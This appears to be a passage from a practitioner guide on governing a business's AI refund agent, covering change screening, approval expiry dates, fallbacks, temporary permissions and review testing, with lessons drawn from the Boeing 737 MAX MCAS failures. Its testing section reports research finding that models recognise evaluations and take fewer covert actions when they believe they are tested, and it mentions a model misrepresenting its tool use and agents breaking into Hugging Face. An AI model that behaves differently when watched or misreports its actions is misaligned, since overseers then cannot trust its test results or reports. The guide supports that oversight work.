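| Replacement in kind | Whether the new part meets the design specification | Not exempt, because nobody can write a full specification for a model |
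| Nuclear | Whether risk rises more than minimally, or a new kind of failure becomes possible | Probably needs approval, because the new model may fail in new ways |
| Railway | How bad a failure could be, and whether people could notice and reverse it | Probably not significant while the cap holds and the old version is still available |
| AI Act | Whether the provider planned for the change, and whether it affects compliance or purpose | Unclear, unless the provider covered upgrades in its first assessment |

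The nuclear criteria are the strictest here. If the company applied them literally, every new model would need a full review. That makes sense for an agent that could do unlimited damage, but it is excessive for one whose payment tool rejects any payment over $100.

The railway criteria suit the refund agent better because they take that protection into account. Their answer could change once the vendor withdraws the old model, because the same upgrade becomes riskier when the company can't go back. The AI Act's test is useful mainly as a reason to decide in advance which upgrades an approval covers.

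### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after Boeing expanded a piece of their flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), without updating its safety assessment. The most detailed account of how the change escaped scrutiny is in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an investigation by specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

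The MAX was a new version of an airliner first approved in 1967. Its aerodynamics put it at risk of failing the FAA's handling requirements in tight turns at high speed, so Boeing wrote the MCAS software. When the nose rose too far in such a turn, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This first version could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time.

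During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably at low speed as it approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift, so it extended MCAS to cover low speeds. The stabiliser has less effect when the aircraft flies slowly, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original. MCAS could now also act in ordinary flight, outside tight turns.

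Boeing analysed failures using Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. It added low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but the review team found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case and concluded that adding low speeds didn't require a new assessment. It also left the low-speed role out of its certification plans.

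The larger limit made the aircraft depend much more on its pilots. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so with the original limit it would have stopped by itself after about two seconds. With the new limit, it could continue for more than nine seconds if the pilots were slow to respond. The review team found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second assumption, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the problem.

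Boeing's MCAS software relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. Under the FAA's rule for modified aircraft, Boeing had to assess the change and the areas it affected. The sensor was the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS didn't affect it, so it fell outside the review, even though a false reading from it could make MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

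The way Boeing described MCAS also made it less likely to attract attention. Its engineers didn't see the software as "new or novel", partly because a military tanker already had a version of it. Boeing treated it as part of the speed trim system, which earlier 737s had. According to notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting, which a US congressional committee later made public, emphasising MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification and training work. The notes include a proposal to describe it outside the company as an addition to speed trim. Information about MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs wasn't fully aware of it.

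Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights, false sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly. Boeing had reasoned that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would correct the stabiliser each time.

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing and the FAA followed the rule for modified aircraft. The process worked for discrete changes but "did not adequately address cumulative effects", the way systems interacted, or human factors. The review team recommended assuming that a change affects the whole aircraft until someone shows otherwise. They also recommended examining the areas that affect a change, which would have included the sensor.

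One of the changes to MCAS more than quadrupled the limit, so the problem wasn't simply many tiny steps adding up. A basic screen would have caught that change if Boeing had applied one to the new version. The risk was also cumulative, because the larger limit, the single sensor and the assumption about pilots became far more dangerous together, and Boeing's analysis never considered them together in the final design.

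### A screening test for agents

A company can turn these lessons into five questions to ask about each proposed change to an agent. If any answer is "yes" or "don't know", the change needs a full review.

1. Does the change give the agent a new ability, new access or a new kind of task?
2. Does it break a condition that the approval record gives as a reason for a limit?
3. Does the company lack test results for the new arrangement on realistic cases?
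4. Would some mistakes become impossible to reverse, or would nobody be checking for them any more?
5. Taken together, have all the changes since the last full review raised the expected monthly loss or the worst credible loss by more than 25%?

The first question adapts the nuclear criteria for new kinds of accident and the AI Act's provisions on intended purpose. The second would have applied to the 737 MAX if Boeing's engineers had written down that the safety case for MCAS assumed a limit of 0.6 degrees. The third is about novelty, and people can answer it by looking for a file of test results. The fourth comes from the railway criteria.

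The last question is how much the changes add up to. The company should measure this total from the last full review, not from the previous change. Otherwise, a manager could raise the cap by 20% 13 times, staying under 25% each time, and take it from $100 to more than $1,000. Because a full review resets the total, it has to cover the whole agent. If reviewers examined only the latest change, the earlier ones would drop out of the total without anyone having considered them together.

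The 25% figure is as arbitrary as the NRC's 10%, and a company might choose a lower one for an agent that could do more harm. It should set the figure before anyone proposes a change, so nobody can adjust it to suit a particular request. It should also limit the number of minor changes between full reviews, perhaps to five, because many effects are too small to measure one at a time. Routine edits that the company has authorised in advance needn't count towards the five, but the running total should include any increase they cause in the measured error rate.

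These questions are too lenient for some agents. A new model can pass the screen if it does well in tests, which is reasonable for the refund agent because its cap is enforced. For an agent that gives medical advice, every new model should get a full review.

### Screening the refund agent's changes

Suppose the refund agent's five changes came in the order shown in the table below. The starting point is the expected loss at approval, $1,800 a month from wrong refunds that nobody caught.

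Suppose also that the new model and the business claims have both passed realistic tests. Managers estimate that the model alone would raise the error rate from 1% to 1.1%, and the business claims alone would raise it to 1.2%. As in the original story, nobody has written down that the cap depends on the checks.

| Change | Expected monthly loss if this were the only change | Result alone | Expected monthly loss with all changes so far | Result with running total |
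|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | $1,980 (up 10%) | Pass | $1,980 (up 10%) | Pass |
| Checks cut from 10% to 2% | $1,960 (up 9%) | Pass | $2,156 (up 20%) | Pass |
| Business customers added | $2,160 (up 20%) | Pass | $2,587 (up 44%) | Full review |
| Cap raised from $100 to $1,000 | $18,000 (ten times as much) | Full review | $25,872 (14 times as much) | Full review |
| Account credit added | Unknown, as the cap doesn't cover credit | Full review | Unknown | Full review |

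The cap and the account credit need a full review however the company counts. The other three changes would not need one if the company judged each alone. Nor would they if it compared each only with the step before, because none adds more than about 20% to the previous figure. If the company adds them up from a fixed starting point, the third change triggers a full review. The reviewers would then see that the company was about to take on less familiar customers, with a less familiar model, while checking a fifth as many refunds. They might accept two of the changes and restore the 10% check until they had a few months of results.

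A note in the approval record linking the cap to the checks would have helped sooner, because cutting the checks would then have failed the second question. The running total helps when nobody wrote that connection down, or when the people who wrote the record didn't foresee the combination.

The reorganisation of the team that approved the agent isn't in the table because it has no immediate effect on losses. It might pass all five questions, but it should still count as one of the five minor changes, because the company may lose the team's knowledge of the limits.

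The expected loss is also a poor measure of the risk of a rare but very large fraud, so the total needs to include the worst credible loss. For example, if account credit has no limit on its daily total, a weekend fraud could cost far more than $40,000, even if the average monthly loss barely changes.

### The case against screening

A screening test gives people a reason to call their changes minor, because a minor change means less work and delay. Often the person judging the change is the one who wants it. The EU's railway rules leave the first judgement to the proposer, and Boeing's meeting notes show people considering how a description would affect their workload. According to the European Commission's published answers about the AI Act, high-risk systems on the market before the Act's start date come under it only if someone significantly modifies them. The owner of an older system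 could therefore also avoid a great deal of work by describing every update as small.

Another objection is that a screener must judge how much a change matters before anyone has analysed it properly. For example, Boeing's reason for not updating its assessment of MCAS came from an assumption that a new assessment might have overturned.

Dropping the screen would make things worse, even though both objections are sound. If a company required a full review of all 10,400 changes, people would still decide which ones deserved attention. They would do so informally, by skimming some reviews or not reporting changes, and nobody could check their reasons afterwards. Under the nuclear rule, an operator who decides that a change doesn't need approval must at least write down the reasons and report the change to the regulator.

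Specific questions can also make it harder to mislabel a change. A colleague can check the answer to "Can the agent pay anyone it couldn't pay before?", while people are likely to argue over "Is this change significant?" If "don't know" counts as "yes", anyone who wants to avoid a review has to produce evidence. The running total also makes it pointless to split a large change into small ones. It works best with measured error rates, since a proposer who supplies the estimates can make them too low.

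Someone with no stake in the changes should also fully review a random sample of those that passed the screen. If the company above reviewed one in 50, it would do about 200 extra reviews a year, taking 100 working days. That is a lot of work, but without it the company would have little idea how often its screen was wrong.

The low-speed version of MCAS would probably have failed these questions, because the larger limit increased the harm a malfunction could do, whatever the engineers believed about the critical speed. That is only weak evidence for the test, since anyone writing questions after an accident can make sure they would have caught it. The next dangerous change may involve something the five questions don't cover, or it may never be tested because nobody noticed it or thought of it as a change.

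## Setting expiry dates and scheduled reviews

A company can only screen the changes it knows about. If a vendor adjusts the refund agent's model without changing its version number, or checkers gradually stop reading what they approve, nobody may ever submit the change for screening. An expiry date covers such cases by reopening the approval on a set day, whether or not anyone has noticed a change. The company has to decide how far off to set that day and what the agent may do if it passes without a decision.

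### Choosing an interval

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends frequent reviews for agents that have broad permissions or can change live data, and less frequent reviews for agents that only provide information. It doesn't specify an interval for either. It lists using a single interval for all agents as a common mistake, along with reviewing permissions only once a year, which can leave excess permissions in place for months. Reviewing every agent on the same date, such as the first Monday in January, is the simplest schedule and easy to remember, but a company with 200 agents would face 100 working days of reviews at once. It would also spend as long on an agent that searches public documents as on one that pays customers.

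Zeltser, who devised the Security Autonomy Matrix, suggests basing the review interval on a cycle the organisation already runs, such as its annual policy review, and adjusting it for each workflow. The damage a mistake could do should count most, followed by how easily someone could reverse it, how much the agent does alone and how strong the safeguards are. The interval must also be long enough for the team to gather evidence. One of his sample rows, for an agent that cleans up old firewall rules, expires every six months because the team can learn enough in that time to reassess the agent.

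Software can monitor permissions between reviews. AWS recommends scanning them continuously, alerting the security team when they change, and using activity logs to find permissions an agent never uses. A person then has to interpret the findings, because an unused permission may be left over from an abandoned project or the agent may need it next month. AWS warns that nobody acts on the findings when scans are used alone, and that manual reviews alone are too infrequent to catch drift in time.

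### What happens when nobody renews

If an expiry date only triggers a reminder, a busy owner can ignore it and the agent will carry on as before. Under Zeltser's rule, when permissions expire, any kind of action the agent could take alone (level 3 or 4 of the matrix) drops to level 2, where a person approves each action. Anything already at level 2 or below stays there. This lasts until the person accountable for the agent reviews its recent record and renews the permissions. Zeltser intends the inconvenience to push that person to renew them promptly, change them or retire the agent.

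OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a similar default with a much shorter deadline. When monitoring software reports that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In both cases, the AI has less freedom if nobody acts, so a slow response can't extend its authority.

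The refund company could apply the rule through its payment tool. On the expiry date, the tool would lower the cap from $100 to $0, so a person would have to release every refund. At 67 refunds a day and three minutes each, this would take staff nearly three and a half hours a day, or about 23 hours for each week the renewal was late. The extra work would be annoying, but customers would still get their money.

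Zeltser's rule also covers reading data, so if the agent looked up four things for each refund, staff would face nearly 270 more requests a day, almost all of them harmless. Staff would probably become less careful as the requests piled up, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. The company would do better to let the look-ups continue and save people's attention for payments. An agent that can read medical files or every employee's mailbox is different, because it could do harm just by reading.

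Many products can't hold one kind of action for approval while letting another run. Zeltser suggests recording that gap along with a manual check that limits the risk. But someone has to remember to do the manual check, and the expiry date was supposed to remove that reliance on memory. Before approving an agent that can do serious damage, a company should confirm that the software can enforce the fallback.

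### When a sudden fallback is unsafe

A security agent might be allowed to disconnect up to five infected computers from the network without asking. If that approval expires at midnight on a Saturday and an intruder arrives at 2 a.m., the agent will wait for an analyst who is asleep while the intruder moves to other machines. An agent moving customer records between databases could also do harm if its approval expired halfway through, because some records might end up in both databases and others in neither.

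A hard stop can disrupt work for weeks, as OpenAI found after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company paused runs in its research clusters in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume. On 18 August, about a month after the break-in, many workloads were still paused, and OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research. The pause was a response to an emergency, not an expired approval, but it shows how long it can take to restore permissions after removing them all at once. Interrupting a service that people depend on would be harder to tolerate than delaying research.

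A company should therefore choose each agent's fallback when it approves the agent. Most agents can finish or reverse their current task and start no new ones. The approval should lapse on a weekday morning, when people are there to take over, and the owner should get warnings one month and one week before. The security agent could keep its authority over five computers for two more weeks, provided it alerts the on-call analyst each time it uses that authority. Only someone senior to the owner should be able to grant a further extension. Otherwise, owners could describe every agent as too important to restrict, and expiry dates would again serve only as reminders.

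### How AI developers combine events and dates

Companies that build AI models set schedules for reassessing a whole model. Those schedules are designed mainly for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so a business can borrow their structure more readily than their intervals.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for risk reporting both on a regular schedule and in response to specific events. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. If it concludes that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy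 dates from July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

In each scheduled report, Anthropic must also describe where its practice departed from the previous report and assess whether its decisions to use risky models internally between reports still look reasonable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy itself, including new definitions of two risk thresholds. A company reviewing an agent could similarly check for changes since the last review that didn't trigger a review.

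Anthropic extended its evaluation interval from three months to six after a round in 2024 finished three days late, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, which is a fair reason, since a hurried review may find less than a late one. But the change also shows how easily an organisation can relax a deadline it sets for itself, and the policy does not automatically restrict models when a report is late.

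OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases reassessment on events. OpenAI reassesses its models when it plans to release a new frontier model, when an agent substantially extends what its systems can do, or when an update brings an unexpectedly large gain. It also reassesses an existing model when a change in how people can use it, such as letting customers retrain or download it, means the earlier assessment no longer applies.

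The framework's history shows a weakness of relying on events to trigger reviews. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached "Critical", the highest level of capability it defines. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and on 18 August it announced that it would revise the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating but still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version, so Astra seems to have reached Critical before OpenAI updated the framework. A one-year expiry date would have made OpenAI review the framework in April 2026, almost four months before it suspected that Astra was Critical. OpenAI might have renewed the framework unchanged, but only after considering whether a Critical model was close.

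OpenAI (2026) gives its fixed dates in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties published in May. The framework commits OpenAI to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will also consider at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, and will assess the framework at least once a year.

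The six-month date comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting its risks. The code's examples include further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or near miss, and evidence that the original tests were misleading. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish updating the report before releasing the changed model.

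For their most capable models, developers must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. They can skip it if the model hasn't changed, if they will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one they have already assessed. A company shouldn't skip an agent's review just because its model hasn't changed, since the agent's users, tools and checkers may have.

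Google DeepMind has set the interval between model tests partly by AI progress. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024 and since revised, it aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning. A business can't observe how much computing power its vendor uses, but it can ask how much models improve over the review interval it is considering.

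### What an interval means as models improve

The rate of improvement differs from task to task, but an assumed rate shows what is at stake in choosing an interval. Suppose that models' ability at some task doubles every three months. A yearly review would then span four doublings, a 16-fold increase. The table compares this with the cost of reviewing 20 higher-risk agents, at half a day each:

| Time between reviews | Increase if ability doubles every three months | Working days of review a year |
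|---|---|---|
| One year | 16-fold | 10 |
| Six months | 4-fold | 20 |
| Three months | 2-fold | 40 |
| One month | 1.3-fold | 120 |

At the same assumed rate, the five years that OSHA allows between hazard revalidations would span 20 doublings, which nobody could sensibly plan for.

A company can check such an assumption against a published measure of similar work. For example, the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. If the best score on a relevant measure has risen several-fold since an agent's last review, the agent's owner has reason to consider moving the next review forward.

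Such measures track ability, not risk. An agent that is 16 times better at a task isn't 16 times more dangerous, and it may well make fewer wrong refunds. The evidence behind an agent's approval still goes out of date, even if the company keeps it on a fixed model version and the agent doesn't improve. Fraudsters can use newer models to write more convincing claims, and the vendor may withdraw the old model, leaving the company to move to one it has never tested. A yearly review can also keep a good agent under limits it stopped needing months ago. A year is therefore too long to rely on the same tests for an agent that acts alone and can do expensive damage, even if nobody can say how much its risk has changed.

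### Temporary permissions

Some permissions exist for a single job and need an end date within hours or weeks. They tend to become permanent because people have a stronger reason to request them than to remove them. Removing a permission might break something, while leaving it in place causes no immediate problem. The person who asked for it may have changed jobs, and the original setting may not be on record. At Torrance, managers reused a variance from 2012 for another job in 2015.

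With just-in-time access, an agent has no standing permission for a job. When the agent needs access, it or its operator requests a specific permission for a stated task and length of time. A person or an automated rule approves the request, and the system issues a credential that expires when the time is up. Nobody has to remember to remove the permission, and anyone who wants to keep it has to ask again.

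AI developers have adopted parts of this approach to protect their own systems. In 2024, Anthropic planned to replace its staff's persistent, high-privilege access to model weights (the files that make up a trained model) with temporary access that required a justification and an employee's approval. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that it had reduced standing privileges in its research environment after the Hugging Face attack. Neither company has published results showing how much these measures help.

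When a permission expires, that doesn't undo what the agent did with it. An agent with an hour's access to an administrator account can create a second account that lasts for years, so somebody should check what the agent created as well as whether its credential expired. If an automated rule grants the same request 50 times a day, the agent effectively has a standing permission, and the company should review it as one.

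A temporary limit needs slightly different treatment because it is a setting, not a credential. Suppose the refund company raises the cap to $1,000 for January returns. It could schedule a program to restore the $100 cap on 1 February, but if the program failed, the higher cap would remain. It is safer for the payment tool to check the date before each refund and apply the $1,000 cap only in January. If managers want to keep the higher cap in February, they can extend it once, for a fixed period. A second extension should count as a permanent change and go through a full review.

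### An expiry date for the refund agent

If the company approves the refund agent on 7 December 2026, the approval should expire on 7 June 2027, after the six months given in its approval record. A rough calculation supports that period.

Suppose a review costs $300 in staff time. Suppose also that once a year, on average, something changes without anyone noticing and adds $180 a month to losses, a tenth of the $1,800 expected at approval. Such a change is equally likely at any point between reviews, so it lasts for half the interval on average. With *T* months between reviews, the average monthly cost is:

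300/*T* + (1/12 × 180 × *T*/2) = 300/*T* + 7.5*T*

The first part is the cost of reviewing and the second is the cost of changes that go unnoticed. The total is lowest when *T* is about 6.3 months. If unnoticed changes were four times as common, the best interval would halve to about three months.

However, the exact review interval makes little difference to average losses. The total is about $123 a month with quarterly reviews, $95 with six-monthly ones and $115 with yearly ones. The calculation also leaves out the worst credible loss, the $40,000 that a fraud could cost over a weekend. Software should test the cap and the daily total every week, so that the company doesn't have to wait until June to find out that either has stopped working. The six-monthly review can then concentrate on questions that need judgement.

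Six months also gives the reviewers enough evidence to tell whether the agent's error rate has doubled. By June, the agent will have paid about 12,000 refunds and staff will have checked 1,200 of them. They will have found about 12 mistakes if the error rate is still 1%, or about 24 if it has doubled. At a 1% error rate, they would rarely find 24 by chance. After one month, the reviewers would be comparing two mistakes with four, and even at a 1% error rate, staff would find four or more about one month in seven.

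The date falls well after the January returns season, on a day when staff can take over if the approval lapses. If the vendor won't let the company stay on a fixed model version, Monday 8 March would be safer, since the model could change several times by June. If an event triggers a full review of the agent before the expiry date, the six months should restart from that review.

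## Carrying out the review

Suppose the refund company finally reopens its agent's approval after a year of changes that nobody considered together. The agent now runs on a new model, issues account credit, serves businesses and can pay up to $1,000 alone, while people check only 2% of its refunds. Whether an expired approval or a failed screening test prompted the review, the company can follow the same six steps:

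1. Hold the change, or narrow the agent's permissions, until the review is finished.
2. Compare the approval record with the live settings.
3. List what could now go wrong.
4. Test for the failures that matter most.
5. Decide what the agent may do.
6. Update the record and tell the people affected.

### Limiting the agent during the review

If the change is not live yet, the company can wait. If it is already live, the safest default is to return to the last reviewed limits. The refund company would put the cap back to $100, go back to checking 10% of refunds, switch off account credit and send business claims to staff. The vendor may have withdrawn the old model, in which case a person could approve every payment until the new model has passed its first tests.

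The paperwork for a review may take half a day, but gathering evidence can take weeks. How far to narrow the agent's permissions in the meantime depends on how much damage it could do. An agent that only drafts letters for people to send can keep its current permissions.

The company should also stop other changes to the agent during the review. If someone rewrites its instructions on Wednesday, Tuesday's tests were run on a different version from the one that will go live. Someone should also save the logs, in case the software deletes them on a schedule.

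### Comparing the record with the live settings

For each entry in the approval record, a reviewer gets the current value from the system that enforces it and marks the entry as unchanged, changed or unknown. An "unknown" counts as a change. Where possible, the reviewer should try the action as well as read the setting, since Anthropic's security exercises were supposed to be offline but were not.

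Reviewers should also compare in the other direction, by listing everything the agent's credentials allow and looking in the record for the reason for each item. Someone who starts from the record will notice that the cap has risen, but may miss account credit, which has no entry. If the company never wrote a record, reviewers have to reconstruct one from logs, payment settings and people's memories, and should treat anything they can't reconstruct as untested.

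### Listing what could now go wrong

This step needs several kinds of expertise, as the CSB advised after the Equilon fire. For the refund agent, the group might include someone who checks refunds, a fraud specialist and the engineer who maintains the payment tool. Their list might begin like this:

| Change | What could go wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It believes a false story that the old model rejected | Run past claims with known answers |
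| Account credit | A customer gets a refund and credit for the same parcel | Make the same claim both ways from a dummy account |
| Business customers | One false claim covers hundreds of parcels | Run business claims that staff have already decided |
| Higher cap | Fraudsters inflate their claims to just under $1,000 | Run altered copies of real claims at several amounts |
| Fewer checks | A fraud runs for longer before anyone sees it | Plant wrong refunds and time how long staff take to find them |

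The group should then consider the changes in pairs, because the worst failures may happen only when two changes combine. Suppose a fraudster finds a story that the new model always believes. If checkers review 10% of claims, they would first see a false one on the tenth attempt, on average, and with a $100 cap per claim the fraud would have cost $1,000 by then. If they review 2%, they would first see one on the 50th attempt, on average, and with a $1,000 cap the fraud would have cost $50,000.

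### How much a clean record proves

Before running new tests, the company can work out what its existing checks have shown. Suppose staff checked 40 refunds last month and found nothing wrong. If the agent's true error rate is *p*, the chance that one randomly chosen refund is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

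(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the company finds no errors in *n* checks, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

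For 2,000 refunds a month, each at the full cap, a month of clean checks gives these upper limits:

| | At first | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds checked | 200 | 40 |
| Error rate below | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Wrong refunds | At most 30 | At most 150 |
| Largest refund the agent can pay alone | $100 | $1,000 |
| Monthly loss | At most $3,000 | At most $150,000 |

The loss that the company can't rule out has grown 50-fold, even though staff would report "no errors found" in both cases. At the 1% error rate assumed earlier, the loss would be about $20,000, so the $150,000 isn't a forecast.

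By the same rule, showing an error rate below 0.1% requires 3,000 checks without an error. That would take 15 months at 200 checks a month, or more than six years at 40.

If staff find mistakes, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 for one mistake, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. An agent with a 1% error rate would typically make two mistakes in 200 checks, which gives an upper limit of about 3.1%. Statistics notes from the University of York use a stricter version with 0.025 instead of 0.05, which changes 3/*n* to about 3.7/*n*. A company comparing two agents should use the same version for both.

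The rule also requires the company to choose the refunds at random, the error rate to stay the same throughout, and staff to recognise every error they look at. If staff miss half the errors, the limit doubles.

Finally, one error must not make another more likely. This is doubtful for refunds, because a fraudster who succeeds once will try again. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), which covers self-driving cars and other software, finds that if an assessor doubts that tests are independent, the doubt eventually undermines the confidence drawn from a failure-free record. A long run without failures may mean that the software is reliable, or that the tests are so alike that they all pass together. For the refund agent, the company would learn little about damaged goods from 200 checks of near-identical late-parcel claims.

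### Whether the old model's record still counts

A reviewer can't assume that a new model has the same error rate as the old one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version that was tested. It says that carrying evidence over between versions of a machine-learning component is probably infeasible, because people can't explain the models well enough. On this view, the refund company's count of clean checks goes back to zero when the model changes.

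Other researchers give old evidence some weight. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes statistical methods that use a vehicle's safe driving before an update to support a claim about its safety afterwards. Some of these methods assume that the update is an improvement. An update to a language model may improve it on average without reducing how often it makes the particular mistake that matters.

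OpenAI's own figures support some caution. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of them rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, while the other nine changed by less. Anyone who assumed no change would have been roughly right about nearly half the categories, but could not have been sure beforehand which ones they were.

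The old model's error rate may not apply to the new model, but reviewers can test the new model on cases the old one handled. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. Among categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Where they could compare it with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, the new method was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. The refund company could run the new model on claims that staff have already checked and compare its decisions with the known answers.

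Across all 20 categories, the method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The method also underestimated calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the test set-up and the live product.

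A replayed refund claim could go wrong in a similar way. If a customer reported a parcel missing in March and the company replays the claim in December, the courier's system may show that the parcel arrived two days after the complaint. The model would then reject the claim based on information that nobody had in March. The replay should use the tracking data from the day of the claim.

### The CONDEA Vista explosion

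A test can also mislead because it is smaller and simpler than the real thing. In 1998, CONDEA Vista's chemical plant in Baltimore began making a detergent ingredient by adding powdered aluminium to its reactor instead of aluminium chloride. The heavier powder settled, and sludge blocked the outlet at the bottom. According to the CSB, a plant chemist tested a sample of the sludge to find a solvent. Water reacted with it, giving off heat and a white gas, but the chemist still judged water suitable. An engineer calculated that a large amount of water, added fast, would absorb the heat.

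The gas could escape freely in the laboratory. The reactor had vents and a relief system, but it was much more enclosed and held far more sludge. The plan also depended on adding the water quickly and without interruption, which is harder with a reactor than with a beaker.

Operators added the water, and the temperature reading rose by only 5 to 10°C before levelling off. The chemist and the engineer went home. But the sensor was in a pipe between the reactor and another vessel, where the liquid wasn't moving, so it didn't show the temperature of the process. During the night, operators added steam to clear the blockage, and the reactor exploded. Three people suffered burns, a fourth injured his back in a fall, and the damage came to about $13 million.

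The refund company could repeat both mistakes. If it tests claims one at a time, it won't find out what happens when a fraudster files 300 overnight. If it relies on complaints to measure errors, it will miss most refunds paid by mistake, because customers rarely complain about receiving money they aren't owed.

### Tests that a model can recognise

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 a mixture of test transcripts and real ChatGPT conversations and asked which were tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, gave many tests away. Conversations replayed from real use looked much more natural, and the model classified them as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of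 the rate for live ones.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) review several experiments on this question in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. But Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being evaluated, so a good result could partly reflect the model's belief that it was being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. One outside evaluator declined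 to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

A company can't rule out the problem by searching the agent's reasoning for the word "test". Heidari and colleagues found signals inside all six models they studied that distinguished tests from ordinary use better than chance, yet an AI judge found any sign of this awareness in at most 6.1% of each model's written answers. That figure depends on how strictly the judge scores, because on a finer scale it gave more than half the answers from some of these models a score above zero.

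The refund company can make its tests harder to recognise by using copies of real claims instead of inventing a "Test Customer 12" who always pays a round number. It could then ask a separate copy of the model to pick out the tests from a mixture of tests and real claims. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers an open tool that measures how easily models detect a given test.

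A shadow run is even closer to real use. The new model receives live claims and decides what to pay, but the payment tool holds its decisions while staff handle the claims as usual. At 67 refunds a day, the company could compare 300 of the model's decisions with those of staff in under a week. However, a shadow run can't show how fraudsters will respond once the new model starts paying claims.

### Choosing what the agent may do

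One review can lead to different decisions about different permissions. The refund company might decide as follows:

| Decision | When it fits | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The evidence supports the current limit | Order searches and courier messages |
| Narrow | The evidence supports less than the agent now has | Return to a $100 cap and 10% checks |
| Widen in stages | More authority would help, but the evidence covers only part of it | Raise the cap again as results come in |
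| Revoke | The purpose has gone, or nobody can limit the harm | Remove account credit, which nobody can justify |
| Authorise future changes in advance | Changes will be frequent, specific and easy to test | Minor updates to the model |

To revoke a permission, the company has to remove both the tool from the agent's menu and the access from its credentials. Reviewers also need to write down why they kept a permission, or the next reviewers won't know whether anyone looked at it.

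### Widening permissions in stages

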